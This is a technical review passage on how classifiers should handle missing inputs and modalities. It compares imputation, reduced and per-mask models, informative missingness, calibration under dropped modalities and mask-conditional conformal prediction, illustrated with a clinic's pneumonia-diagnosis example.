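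### Imputation against reduced models

A system can avoid imputation by switching to a classifier trained without the missing input. In the clinic, a classifier trained on notes alone would estimate the 30% directly. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost call such a classifier a reduced model, and in 2007 they found that researchers seldom mentioned or used the method.

The researchers compared reduced models with imputation on 15 datasets, using decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features. They trained the trees on complete data, then deleted from each test case the features that the tree tested first, as these usually matter most. To handle the missing features, they either filled in a predicted value, averaged over the possible values, or trained a new tree without those features (a reduced model). Compared with having all the features, the reduced models lost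 3.76% of their accuracy on average, while filling in a predicted value lost 8.73% and averaging lost 12.98%. The reduced models did better than filling in a predicted value on 14 of the 15 datasets and better than averaging on 13.

The poor result for averaging is consistent with the theory, because the trees did not average in the way the theory requires. They used the method of C4.5, a popular decision-tree program, which weights each possible value by its frequency among the training cases that reached the same test. The correct weight is its frequency among cases that share all the observed features. If the notes make a clear scan almost certain, weights that ignore the notes will be badly off. Trees also tend to leave out features that duplicate others, so when the feature they kept is missing, they cannot use its duplicate even if it is in the data.

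The pattern across datasets supports this explanation. Filling in a predicted value generally worked better than averaging where the other features predicted the missing one well, and worse where they did not. Each method did very badly on some datasets. The reduced models were much more consistent. With logistic regression, a simpler kind of classifier, they were more accurate than filling in on all 15 datasets, though by an average of only 2.59%.

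The study is seriously limited as evidence about abstention, because Saar-Tsechansky and Provost required an answer for every case and measured only accuracy. In the scan example, filling in and averaging have the same accuracy but lead to different decisions at c = 0.2. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost do mention declining as an option, and note that choosing it well requires knowing the cost of inaction as well as the cost of error.

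The main objection to reduced models is that each mask needs its own. This is infeasible with forty separate features, and one suggestion is to store models for the most common masks and impute for the rest. Far fewer models are needed when the inputs that go missing are whole modalities. A system with notes and a scan needs one extra model to cover a missing scan, and a system with four modalities needs at most fifteen models. Alternatively, one network can learn to handle every mask if its training removes modalities at random.

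*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) compared imputation with this newer approach. The task was to predict which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov removed every combination of four costly modalities (MRI, PET, spinal fluid tests and genotype) and tried five treatments on the same network design. Two were forms of imputation: one filled in the mean, and the other averaged over twenty plausible values. A third filled in the mean and added a flag marking it as imputed. The last two trained the network with modalities randomly removed. One of these put a learned placeholder in place of each missing modality, and the other left the gap empty.

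All five treatments performed similarly. The chance that the model ranked a person who developed dementia above one who did not was between 88.1% and 89.7%, compared with about 91% on complete data. Mean filling was the weakest and mean filling with a flag the strongest. These two also differed most on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 0.132 for mean filling and 0.121 with the flag. That order is as expected from the theory, but the differences are within the margin of error. After a correction fitted to held-out cases, calibration was also good on average for all five. These averages cover fifteen masks, so confidence could still be badly wrong under one of them.

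Kamalov found a clearer difference in the explanations. A standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs assigned between 12% and 23% of the credit to modalities that the model had not received. The share was highest for averaging over plausible values and lowest for mean filling with a flag. So a system that uses imputation can compute a sound probability and still produce an explanation that might lead a doctor to think the patient had had a PET scan.

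### Generating the missing modality

Modern generators can produce a convincing brain scan from another kind of scan, but a sharper image may not give a better diagnosis. *Unified Multimodal Model for Brain MRI Imputation and Understanding* (2026) compared several methods of diagnosing from incomplete MRI examinations. Two methods that generate the missing images did poorly, while two that use a learned summary of the available images reached reasonable accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the generators and the diagnostic model were trained separately, so the diagnostic model could not make good use of the generated images. The theory predicts that this mismatch can occur. A new model trained to generate and diagnose together reached 74.47% accuracy with only one MRI sequence available, although its images were no more faithful than those of the specialised generators, and sometimes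 slightly less so.

The most extensive recent comparison, *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested 27 methods for recognising sentiment and emotion in videos from words, voice and facial expression, using four datasets. When modalities went missing at random, the best methods were those that generate the missing modality and those that adapt an existing model to work without it. On one large collection of opinion videos, with about two thirds of all modalities removed, the best generating method had an F1 score of 76.5 out of 100 and the best adapting method 75.6. When the same modalities were missing every time, methods that learn a common representation of complete and incomplete inputs were more balanced.

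Neither approach is better overall, and the benchmark's rules affect the result. Lin and colleagues don't let methods assume during training which modalities will be missing or how often, because developers seldom know this in advance. This restriction is realistic, but it puts methods at a disadvantage if they rely on the same pattern of missing inputs in training and in use, the condition under which simple filling provably works. Like most work in this field, the benchmark also requires an answer in every case.

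Two studies of medical diagnosis support generating what is missing. In *A Generative Imputation Method for Multimodal Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025), a classifier that used generated brain-imaging data reached 86.87% accuracy, which was 8.6% better than using only complete cases and 9.4% better than filling in zeros. Both are weak baselines, and a model built for incomplete inputs would have been a harder test. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by changing only the filler. Its generator, which reconstructs the network's internal representation of the missing modality instead of the raw data, did better than mean filling and two standard statistical methods on both datasets. The statistical methods, one of which was multiple imputation, did not consistently beat the mean. A likely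 reason is that the network could already handle missing inputs, so better filler helped little.

### Rejecting doubtful imputations

One way to avoid misleading imputations is to reject the cases where imputation is unreliable. Bak and Hansen (2016), in *Data Driven Estimation of Imputation Error*, call this imputation with a reject option. Their program deletes values from the complete cases in a dataset, using every pattern of missing values found in the incomplete cases. It then imputes the deleted values and measures how far each imputed value is from the true one. For a new incomplete case, it estimates the error from similar cases with similar gaps and rejects the case if the estimate is above a limit.

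With the same limit throughout, the most elaborate imputation method tested accepted 11 of 26 incomplete heart-scan records, while mean filling accepted 8. Of 185 incomplete kidney-disease records, the elaborate method accepted 101 and mean filling 86. The gap was much larger on crocodile skull measurements with simulated damage, where the elaborate method accepted 90 of 91 and mean filling only 20.

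This reject option differs from Chow's because it limits the error in the filled-in value rather than the chance of a wrong answer. If the notes already settle the diagnosis, the assistant can answer safely however badly it guesses the scan. But if the scan is easy to guess and the diagnosis is still only 55% likely, even a perfect guess of the scan doesn't justify an answer. Bak and Hansen partly allow for this by suggesting that users may set the limit based on the final classification errors, but a single limit still can't separate these two cases.

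The classifier in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better* (2022) uses a test closer to the decision. It answers when the most probable class leads the next by more than the missing feature's power to tell those two classes apart. In the clinic, a shadow would overturn "no pneumonia", so a test of this kind would presumably abstain, even at c = 0.35, where Chow's rule gives an answer. Choosing whether to abstain also requires knowing how likely the missing input is to change the answer and what abstaining costs. The classifier never abstains when all features are present, although a complete case can be just as ambiguous.

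Other systems carry the uncertainty about the missing input through to the answer, which is closer to what the averaging formula requires. *Are you SURE?* (2025) reconstructs a missing modality, estimates the reconstruction error, and calculates how much that error could affect the output, so the system can return "not sure" as its reply. *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (2026) uses such error estimates to limit a classifier's reliance on uncertain features.

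Both depend on good error estimates, which an accurate imputer does not always provide. Hossain and Milani (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six imputation methods and found that accuracy and calibration often diverged. SoftImpute, which fills gaps by finding a few underlying patterns in the data, was competitive in accuracy but often poorly calibrated. MICE, a much older method that predicts each variable from the others and adds random variation, had fairly stable calibration, so it may well be the better choice for Chow's rule.

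A more direct approach is to add a penalty for each missing input. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that skips missing values instead of filling them in. The model was generally better calibrated than ensembles of decision trees. The researchers then raised its uncertainty in proportion to the importance of the missing values. In theory, this counts the missing information twice, because a correct posterior given the observed inputs already reflects it. The penalty can help only if the model is already overconfident on incomplete cases.

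The results of Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues don't settle whether the penalty for missing inputs improves the choice of which cases to reject. On 882 validation records, rejecting the most uncertain cases without the penalty kept 88% of the records and raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. With the penalty, the model kept 86% and gained 3.8 points. The gain per rejected case is about the same, so the improvement may come simply from rejecting more cases. Their better argument for tracking missing inputs is that two patients with the same low confidence may need different things. If a test is missing, the doctor can order it, but if the case is ambiguous with every test done, the patient may need a specialist.

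## What if the absence of an input is itself evidence?

In the clinic's example so far, scans went missing for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. Suppose instead that pneumonia leaves many patients too breathless to lie still, so that scans are missing for 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Suppose also that, within each of these groups, patients with a shadow lose their scans as often as patients without one. For 2,000 patients with notes like those of the patient with the cough, the numbers are then:

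| What arrives | With pneumonia | Without | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Notes and a scan with a shadow | 270 | 45 | 86% |
| Notes and a clear scan | 90 | 1,215 | 7% |

A missing scan now raises the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 63%. At c = 0.35 an answer requires 65% confidence, so the assistant should abstain. An assistant that ignores the mask still gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 70% and gives that answer. It is wrong for 63% of patients without a scan, so its expected loss is 0.63, compared with 0.35 for abstaining.

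The presence of a scan is also evidence. Patients who manage to get a scan are less likely to be ill, so a shadow now means an 86% probability of pneumonia instead of 90%. At c = 0.12, the assistant should answer only if it is at least 88% confident. An assistant that ignores the mask would still use 90% and answer for patients with a shadow when it should abstain, even though none of their inputs is missing.

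### Rubin's three mechanisms

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three mechanisms, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Data are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a value doesn't depend on the case, as when a server randomly drops one upload in ten. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance depends only on recorded values, as when older patients' scans are missing more often but the notes always give the patient's age. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, as when the patients whose scans would show the largest shadows are the least able to lie still.

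Rubin asked when a researcher can ignore why data are missing while estimating a parameter, such as how much a shadow raises the odds of pneumonia among all patients. With the usual likelihood methods, the researcher can do so if the data are missing at random. Prediction is a different task, and *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) argues that it needs different categories of missingness.

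The clinic's training records include every patient's eventual diagnosis, and the chance of a missing scan depends only on that diagnosis. The scans are therefore missing at random under the definition in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, which counts the outcome among the observed values. A researcher could use these records to estimate the effect of a shadow correctly. But when the assistant is in use, nobody knows the diagnosis yet, and a missing scan is evidence about it.

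An input can also be missing not at random without its absence being evidence of disease. Suppose uploads fail when the image file is too large, and file size is unrelated to pneumonia. Whether a scan is missing then depends on the scan itself, but its absence doesn't change the probability of pneumonia.

### Two probabilities for the same patient

Catoire and colleagues separate two probabilities that a system might try to estimate:

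P(answer | observed values)

P(answer | observed values, mask)

Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what drugs they take. If the answer is missing, the first probability is the overall rate of brain injury. The second is the rate among patients who could not answer, which is higher. The two also differ for patients who do answer, since being able to answer is evidence against a brain injury.

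The two probabilities agree for every patient if, for each mask, the outcome is independent of the mask given the values observed under it. For systems that will only handle complete cases, Catoire and colleagues also define a weaker condition, which requires this independence only when nothing is missing. The clinic's scans violate both conditions.

Chow's rule needs the second probability, because the mask is part of what the system has observed. This probability is also easier to learn, since the clinic only has to count how many of the 380 patients without scans had pneumonia. To find the first probability for a patient with a shadow, which is 90%, the clinic would also need to know how many of the 380 would have had a shadow. No record contains that, so the clinic would have to make assumptions about why scans go missing.

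Catoire and colleagues ran simulations with two inputs, one of which was sometimes missing, under five scenarios for why it was missing. Each run had 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases, with 0% to 70% of the values missing. In two scenarios the absence was uninformative, and the best predictor with the mask did no better than the best one without it. In the other three, using the mask reduced the error. Fitting a separate model for each mask came very close to the best possible result in all five scenarios, while multiple imputation without the mask did so only in the two uninformative ones. These conditions were easy for every method because the models were linear and only one input could be missing.

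Their hospital data cover 678 patients who came to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents, of whom 147 (21.7%) had severe injuries. The task was to predict these injuries from age, mental state, clotting disorders and low blood oxygen. Whether staff had recorded a patient's oxygen status mattered far more than the status itself. According to the study's counts, severe injuries occurred in 18% of patients with low oxygen, 18% of patients without it, and 40% of the 121 patients with no record. A missing record was therefore a bad sign in these data, although Catoire and colleagues had suggested that staff might skip the measurement for patients who looked well.

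The comparison of methods is harder to interpret than the raw counts, and is weaker evidence that the absence was informative. On the Brier score, where lower is better, separate models for each mask scored 0.165, multiple imputation without the mask 0.228, and multiple imputation with flags for missing values 0.299. Catoire and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the mask helps prediction. However, predicting a 21.7% risk for every patient would score about 0.170, so the separate models barely beat a constant prediction and both imputation methods did worse. The imputation methods also scored badly on the 424 patients with nothing missing, so their poor scores probably weren't due only to how they handled missing values.

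### One model per mask

One of Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's reduced models would learn from the notes of all 2,000 patients, with or without a scan, and give 30%. *Missing data and prediction* (Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume, 2018) proposes pattern submodels, each of which learns only from cases with the same mask. The submodel for a missing scan would learn from the 380 patients without one and give 63%.

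Their argument for this method is short. The total expected loss is the sum, over all masks, of the probability of each mask times the expected loss under it:

E[loss] = Σ P(mask) × E[loss | mask]

Each submodel affects only its own term, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the total, whatever the reason for the missing data. This works for any loss that adds up case by case, including the loss that Chow's rule minimizes. It can fail for measures that compare cases with different missing inputs, such as the probability that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one.

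*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* proves that a single model trained on filled-in data can reach the same optimum. With three inputs, each case is a point in space. If one input is missing and a formula fills it in from the other two, all the cases with that mask lie on a surface. If two are missing, the cases lie on a curve. The surfaces for different masks generally cross only along thin lines, so a case's position almost always reveals which inputs were filled in. A sufficiently flexible learner can therefore give each mask its own probabilities without receiving the mask.

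The drawback is that two nearly identical points, one real and one filled in, may need very different answers. The best predictor then has sudden jumps, which take a lot of data to learn. In the paper's simulations, with 100,000 training cases and half of all values deleted, passing the mask to the network along with the filled-in data still improved predictions markedly when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself. A system that has the mask should therefore use it as an input.

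### Too few cases per mask

These guarantees hold in the limit of infinite data, but a rare mask may have only a few cases. In Bordeaux, 15 patients lacked both the oxygen and the clotting records. The separate model scored 0.343 on these patients, much worse than the 0.236 for multiple imputation without the mask.

Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume suggest a compromise. If a mask has fewer training cases than about twice the number of inputs, they use a model trained on every case that has the required inputs, whatever else is present. They tested this on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, predicting a severity score from ten measurements. Ten measurements allow 1,024 masks, but only 23 occurred. On the original data, all the methods did about equally well. Pattern submodels did better only after the researchers added 25 points to the score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement,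 which made its absence strongly informative. Their prediction error was then about half that of multiple imputation.

*When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (Muller, Scornet and Josse, 2026) studies how much data the method needs with logistic regression. It proves that if a logistic model fits the complete data and the inputs are normally distributed under each mask, then for each mask some logistic model comes within about 3.6 percentage points of the true posterior. An error of this size adds at most 0.036 to the expected loss of choosing between answering and abstaining, which is small enough for most uses of Chow's rule.

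Reaching that accuracy takes many cases. Muller and colleagues simulated five inputs, each missing a quarter of the time, with training sets of 500 to 50,000 cases. In a set of 500, a mask that leaves only one particular input appears once or twice. At that size, filling in the mean was a good baseline. With large training sets and inputs that were distributed differently under each mask, separate models were the only method whose errors seemed to shrink towards zero. Filling in the mean and adding the mask did almost as well on average, with an error rate about 2 percentage points higher at 50,000 cases. Under two of the masks, though, the gap was 5 points, so an average over masks can hide poor results for a particular group of patients.

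In 18 of 20 real datasets that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common masks covered more than 80% of the cases. A soybean dataset with 36 inputs had only nine of the 68 billion possible masks. But iterative imputation was more reliable overall on these datasets than a separate model for each mask, and adding the mask after imputation often made the results worse. Separate models are a sensible choice for a multimodal system with a few masks and thousands of cases under each. For a mask with twenty cases, any method will give only a rough estimate of the posterior.

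### When the reasons for missing inputs change

A system that learns from the mask depends on inputs going missing for the same reasons in use as in training. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of family doctors who do not measure cholesterol in patients they consider healthy. A missing measurement is then a good sign, so a model can learn to lower its estimate of heart risk. But once doctors learn that the measurement affects the model's estimate, they may start ordering it for different patients, and its absence would then no longer mean the same thing. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* warns of such feedback loops and concludes that these models need constant monitoring and revision.

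Groenwold measured the effect in 20,000 simulated people, about a third of whom had the outcome. One predictor was missing for half of them, mostly those at low risk. A model that replaced each missing value with a constant and flagged it as missing ranked a person with the outcome above one without it 69.9% of the time. A model that had the predictor for everyone did so 66.3% of the time. The first model did better because a missing value also reflected a risk factor that nobody had recorded.

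When Groenwold then made the predictor go missing at random, the figure for the model with the flag fell to 54.1%, little better than chance. When everyone had the predictor, the model ranked people as well as the one trained on complete data, but it overstated their risk by about 10 percentage points on average. When nobody had it, the model gave everyone a risk of about 20%, although the true rate was about 34%. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.25, it would have answered "no" for everybody at 80% confidence and been wrong about a third of the time. Multiple imputation without a flag did worse than the model with the flag under the original mechanism, but better when the gaps were random.

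A change in how often inputs go missing is less serious than a change in why they go missing. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved that the probability of each answer given the observed values and the mask stays the same when the rate changes, as long as the mask is recorded and the chance of losing an input depends at most on inputs that are always present. An assistant that has learned the right posterior for each mask can therefore keep using it if the server starts dropping 30% of uploads instead of 10%.

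This protection disappears if missing values look like real ones. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region were. The records omitted many vaccinations given at pharmacies and stadiums. A new question on the intake form could abruptly change the records even if the patients stayed the same. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, two inputs carry the same signal, and zeros replace missing values. The first input is nearly always missing in training, and the second is nearly always missing in use. A linear model learns to rely on the second input, so in use it does no better than guessing the average. In another example, the model trained before the change does worse than that guess by an arbitrarily large factor.

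The clinic's assistant could make more errors if scans go missing for a new reason, even when the mask is correct. Suppose the assistant has learned that a missing scan means a 63% probability of pneumonia, and then a server fault erases everyone's scans. The mask is still (1, 0), but the correct probability is now 30%. At c = 0.4, which requires 60% confidence, the assistant answers "pneumonia" for every patient and is wrong for 70% of them. An assistant that ignored the mask would answer "no pneumonia" and be wrong for 30%.

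Catoire and colleagues therefore present the choice between the two probabilities as a trade-off between using more information and risking its distortion. They correctly point out that such a change does not affect a correct estimate of the probability without the mask, but a stable probability can still lead to the wrong decision. With breathless patients, the 30% led the assistant to answer when it should have abstained. It would be better for the clinic to also record why an input is missing, with separate codes for "patient could not be scanned" and "upload failed", so that the assistant can learn a probability for each.

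### Failures absent from training

Recording why an input is missing helps only if that cause occurred in training. If the mask is new, or a familiar mask has a new cause, the system has no examples from which to learn the posterior. The failures most closely tied to danger may be the least represented in training. For example, builders of driving datasets may discard samples recorded in bad weather.

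One common precaution is to delete inputs during training. *MIRRAMS* (2025) adds extra masks to the training data to stand in for the unknown ones that the model will meet in use. This prepares a model to work with whatever inputs remain, but random deletions are unrelated to the outcome. The clinic's assistant would learn 30% from them, which is correct for a server fault but wrong for breathless patients. The fallback that Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume use for rare masks has the same limitation. Another approach is to train a model to rely less on inputs that are likely to be missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) develops this approach but acknowledges that such models can also get worse when the pattern of missing inputs changes.

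By Bayes' rule, a missing scan multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the rate of missing scans among patients with the disease divided by the rate among those without it. The odds from the notes are 3 to 7, so at c = 0.35 the assistant should answer "no pneumonia" if this ratio is below about 1.3, answer "pneumonia" if it is above about 4.3, and abstain in between. With the breathless patients the ratio is 4, so the assistant should abstain. For a new kind of failure, the ratio can't be calculated from the old records, so someone has to estimate it from knowledge of the equipment and the patients.

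If the cause is uncertain, the assistant can average over the possible causes, as it would over plausible scans. Suppose a scan is missing because of either a server fault, which leaves the probability of pneumonia at 30%, or breathlessness, which raises it to 63%. If both causes are equally likely, the probability of pneumonia is about 47% and the assistant should abstain. At c = 0.35, it should abstain whenever the chance of breathlessness is above about 15%. A clinic that lets its assistant answer "no pneumonia" from the notes during an unexplained failure is therefore assuming at least an 85% chance that the failure is unrelated to its patients' health.

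## Do multimodal classifiers become less confident when an input disappears?

Early tests found that multimodal classifiers often do not become less confident when an input disappears. In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed modalities from test cases and measured the share of removals that raised the classifier's confidence, the number that Chow's rule compares with 1 − c. From a case with four modalities, they removed three at random, one at a time, and compared confidence before and after each removal.

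The tests covered three classifiers. CPM-Nets works from whatever inputs are present, MIWAE imputes the missing ones, and MMTM combines colour and depth images of scenes. MMTM became more confident in more than half of the cases where an input was removed. Always giving the same modality less weight would not have helped, because the classifiers relied too heavily on one modality in some cases and on the other in the rest.

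The proposed remedy is a penalty during training. Whenever the classifier is more confident without a modality than with it, the difference counts as a loss:

penalty = max(0, confidence without the modality − confidence with it)

The training program multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual classification loss. If confidence falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. A stricter version, which rewarded every further drop in confidence, left the classifier with almost no confidence in any incomplete case. The table gives the share of removals that raised confidence, first without the penalty and then with it.

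| Dataset | CPM-Nets | MIWAE | MMTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23% → 13% | 39% → 8% | |
| Faces | 39% → 15% | 21% → 14% | |
| Handwritten digits | 18% → 3% | 34% → 30% | |
| Birds | 3% → 2% | 23% → 20% | |
| Animals | 44% → 29% | 13% → 9% | |
| Scenes (NYUD2) | | | 58% → 47% |
| Scenes (SUN RGB-D) | | | 57% → 53% |

Accuracy on complete inputs also rose a little, mostly by less than it varied between training runs. The gain was larger on damaged inputs. On bird data with heavy noise in one modality, the accuracy of CPM-Nets rose from 71% to 81%.

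These experiments differ considerably from a failed upload. For the faces, digits and animals, the modalities were different sets of measurements computed from the same picture, and only the birds came with text. MMTM cannot run with an input missing, so the researchers added heavy noise to that input instead of removing it. Its high rates therefore show how it reacts to an unfamiliar input, not how it computes a posterior with fewer inputs.

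### When confidence should rise

Ma and colleagues justify the penalty with the result from information theory that adding inputs never reduces the information about the answer. That result holds on average, as does the convexity result for Chow's rule, but the penalty applies to each case separately.

In the earlier example, the patients have a 10% probability of pneumonia based on their notes, and one in ten has a scan with a doubtful shadow. For that tenth, losing the scan correctly raises confidence from 55% to 90%, so a classifier with perfect posteriors would break the rule and incur a penalty of 0.35 each time.

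The classifier could avoid the penalty in two ways, both harmful at c = 0.2. It could lower its confidence from the notes alone to 55%. It can't tell which patients have the shadow when the scans are missing, so it would have to do this for the whole group, abstaining at a loss of 0.2 when answering has an expected loss of 0.1. Or it could raise its confidence for patients with a visible shadow to 90% and give an answer that is wrong 45% of the time. In practice training would settle on a compromise, but any positive weight on the penalty would still pull the classifier at least slightly away from the correct posterior, because the usual classification loss has zero slope there and the penalty does not.

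Even a rate above one half need not mean that anything is wrong. Suppose a scan lowers the probability of pneumonia to zero for 40% of patients and raises it to 30% for the other 60%. The probability based on the notes alone is 18%. For the 60%, losing the scan then raises confidence that they don't have pneumonia from 70% to 82%, and all these figures are correct. Conversely, a classifier that gave 70% confidence for every case, regardless of its inputs, would score perfectly on this measure.

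A rise in *average* confidence when an input is removed would prove an error, because correct posteriors rule it out. Poor calibration under some mask would also prove an error. The share of cases in which confidence rises establishes neither problem. Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the rises were mistakes. Across training runs of MMTM, this share correlated strongly (0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets) with a separate measure of how much the network had come to depend on a single modality. The penalty is probably a useful but crude correction for that dependence. For Chow's rule, checking calibration under each mask would be better.

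### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need a calibrated model because it returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. It guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. This guaranteed frequency is called conformal coverage, or just coverage below.

Suppose the clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, and it has 99 patients with known diagnoses whom it did not use for training. It proceeds as follows:

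1. For each of the 99 patients, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Say this is 0.75.
3. For a new patient, it computes the same score for every possible diagnosis and keeps those at or below the threshold. Here that means every diagnosis with a stated probability of at least 25%.

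For the patient with the cough, the notes alone give a 30% probability of pneumonia and a 70% probability of no pneumonia, so the set contains both diagnoses. Adding a clear scan changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%, which leaves only "no pneumonia" in the set.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This guarantee holds however bad the assistant's probabilities are, but a poor assistant gets a high threshold and large sets. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If no two scores are equal, coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above 90%.

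Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that this guarantee still holds when missing values are imputed, whatever the reason they are missing, provided that the imputation method treats all cases alike. But the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients have scans, and 95% of their sets contain the right diagnosis. Overall coverage is still 90% if only 45% of the sets for the remaining patients contain the right diagnosis.

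This happens because the same threshold is used for every mask. A case without its most informative input is harder to predict, and a threshold that mostly reflects easier cases is too low for it. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, coverage dropped far below the target when the most important input was missing, and dropped further as more inputs were removed. Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, measured this on simulated data with ten inputs, each missing half the time. With ordinary imputation followed by conformal prediction, coverage was 90.6% overall but 61.8% under the worst mask, and it was below 90% for more than 100 of the 1,024 masks.

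Coverage can also be too low for complete cases. Zaffran and colleagues predicted the blood platelet level of 28,855 trauma patients from seven measurements. The standard method's coverage exceeded the 90% target overall but fell below it for patients with no missing measurements.

Their remedy is to give the calibration cases the same gaps as the new case. If the new patient has no scan, the program deletes the calibration patients' scans, recomputes their scores and sets its threshold from those. The exact version uses only calibration cases that have every input the new case has, so it may run out of cases. A second version keeps all the calibration cases, but its predictions are wider. The proof for both versions assumes that inputs go missing completely at random and that the pattern of missing inputs gives no further information about the answer. Both assumptions fail for the breathless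 patients.

### A classifier with a threshold for every mask

Moayedikia's Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion (MCCF) uses the mask in both the classifier and the thresholds. During training, MCCF randomly drops each modality with a probability of 20% or 30%, depending on the dataset, so the network has to learn to classify under every mask.

For each modality, the network produces an amount of evidence for every possible answer. It adds 1 to each amount and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If the notes yield 2 units of evidence for pneumonia and 6 against, the amounts become 3 and 7, and the probability of pneumonia is 30%. Vacuity measures how little evidence there is. It equals the number of possible answers divided by the total, here 2/10. A missing modality yields no evidence, so its vacuity is 1.

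The network then combines the evidence from two modalities, e₁ and e₂, separately for each of the K possible answers:

combined evidence = e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/K

If the scan is missing, its terms are zero and the 30% from the notes stands, without any imputation. Now suppose the scan arrives and its shadow yields 4 units for pneumonia and none against. The combined evidence is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 for pneumonia and 6 against, which gives a probability of 11/18, or 61%. The assistant's confidence has fallen from 70% to 61% because the scan contradicts the notes, while the vacuity has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11 because there is more evidence in total. MCCF can therefore register that an input is missing without forcing confidence down in every case, which the penalty of 2023 could not do. (The full network also draws evidence from all the inputs jointly and adds it by the same formula, so vacuity need not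 fall every time.)

The product term raises the probability when modalities agree, as if they were independent evidence. If the notes quote the radiologist's reading of the scan, the formula counts the same finding twice and overstates the probability. The thresholds protect against such errors.

MCCF sets a separate threshold for each mask, using only calibration cases with that mask. An answer's score is 1 minus its probability, plus a multiple of the vacuity. The vacuity term raises every answer's score by the same amount, so if two cases have the same mask and the same probabilities, the one with less evidence, and therefore higher vacuity, gets the smaller set. Despite this term, sets grow when a modality is missing because the probabilities are flatter and the threshold is different.

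Moayedikia tested MCCF on simulated data and three real tasks: recognising digits from a picture and a recording, rating the sentiment of a video clip on a seven-level scale, and deciding whether a passage from a talk is humorous. The modalities in the clips and talks are words, voice and facial expression. The comparison method used the same network with one threshold for all masks. The target was 90%.

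| | Digits (10 answers) | Sentiment (7) | Humour (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold: coverage with all inputs | 89.3% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| One threshold: coverage with some missing | 66.7% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| MCCF: coverage with all inputs | 89.3% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| MCCF: coverage with some missing | 88.9% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| One threshold: answers per set | 1.79 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| MCCF: answers per set | 5.65 | 4.72 | 1.72 |
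| MCCF: accuracy with all inputs | 71.3% | 45.3% | 60.7% |
| MCCF: accuracy averaged over masks | 57.4% | 43.0% | 57.6% |

The gap between complete and incomplete cases shrinks from 5–23 percentage points to less than 1. With all inputs present, accuracy is within about two points of that of two other classifiers on the same network, so the coverage reduces accuracy little or not at all.

The comparison overstates MCCF's advantage, though. A single threshold should average about 90% if the calibration cases have the same mix of masks as the test cases. Its averages were 74%, 93% and 94%, too far from 90% to be chance. The single threshold's calibration cases must therefore have differed from the test cases, and the 89.3% on complete digits suggests that the calibration digits were complete too. A single threshold calibrated on the right mix would probably have narrowed the gap with MCCF.

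MCCF's sets are also large, averaging more than half of the ten possible answers for digits. Their size accurately reflects how little the recordings reveal, but a person learns little from sets this large.

Vacuity tracks the importance of the missing input fairly well. For humour, it is between 0.07 and 0.09 whenever the words are present and about 0.19 whenever they are missing. But it is a poor guide to the chance of error. Sentiment accuracy is 45.3% with either the words alone or all three modalities, yet vacuity is higher with the words alone. For humour with all inputs, vacuity is low, but the network is wrong 39% of the time. A clinic could use vacuity to explain the assistant's uncertainty, but it is not a suitable replacement for a probability in Chow's rule.

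### When the absence is informative

Moayedikia deleted the test inputs at random, in equal numbers for each mask, so the experiments do not cover informative missingness. In principle, a separate threshold for each mask can handle it, because the counting argument works within each mask whatever the reason for the missing input. This requires that inputs be missing for the same reasons in the calibration cases as in the new ones.

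Deleting inputs from complete calibration cases does not meet this condition. Suppose the clinic wants 65% coverage and sets its threshold for patients without a scan by deleting scans at random. The assistant gives all of these patients a 70% probability of having no pneumonia, so the set {no pneumonia} covers 70% of the calibration patients, which meets the target. But if scans are missing in practice because ill patients are breathless, 63% of the patients without scans have pneumonia, and the same set covers only 37%.

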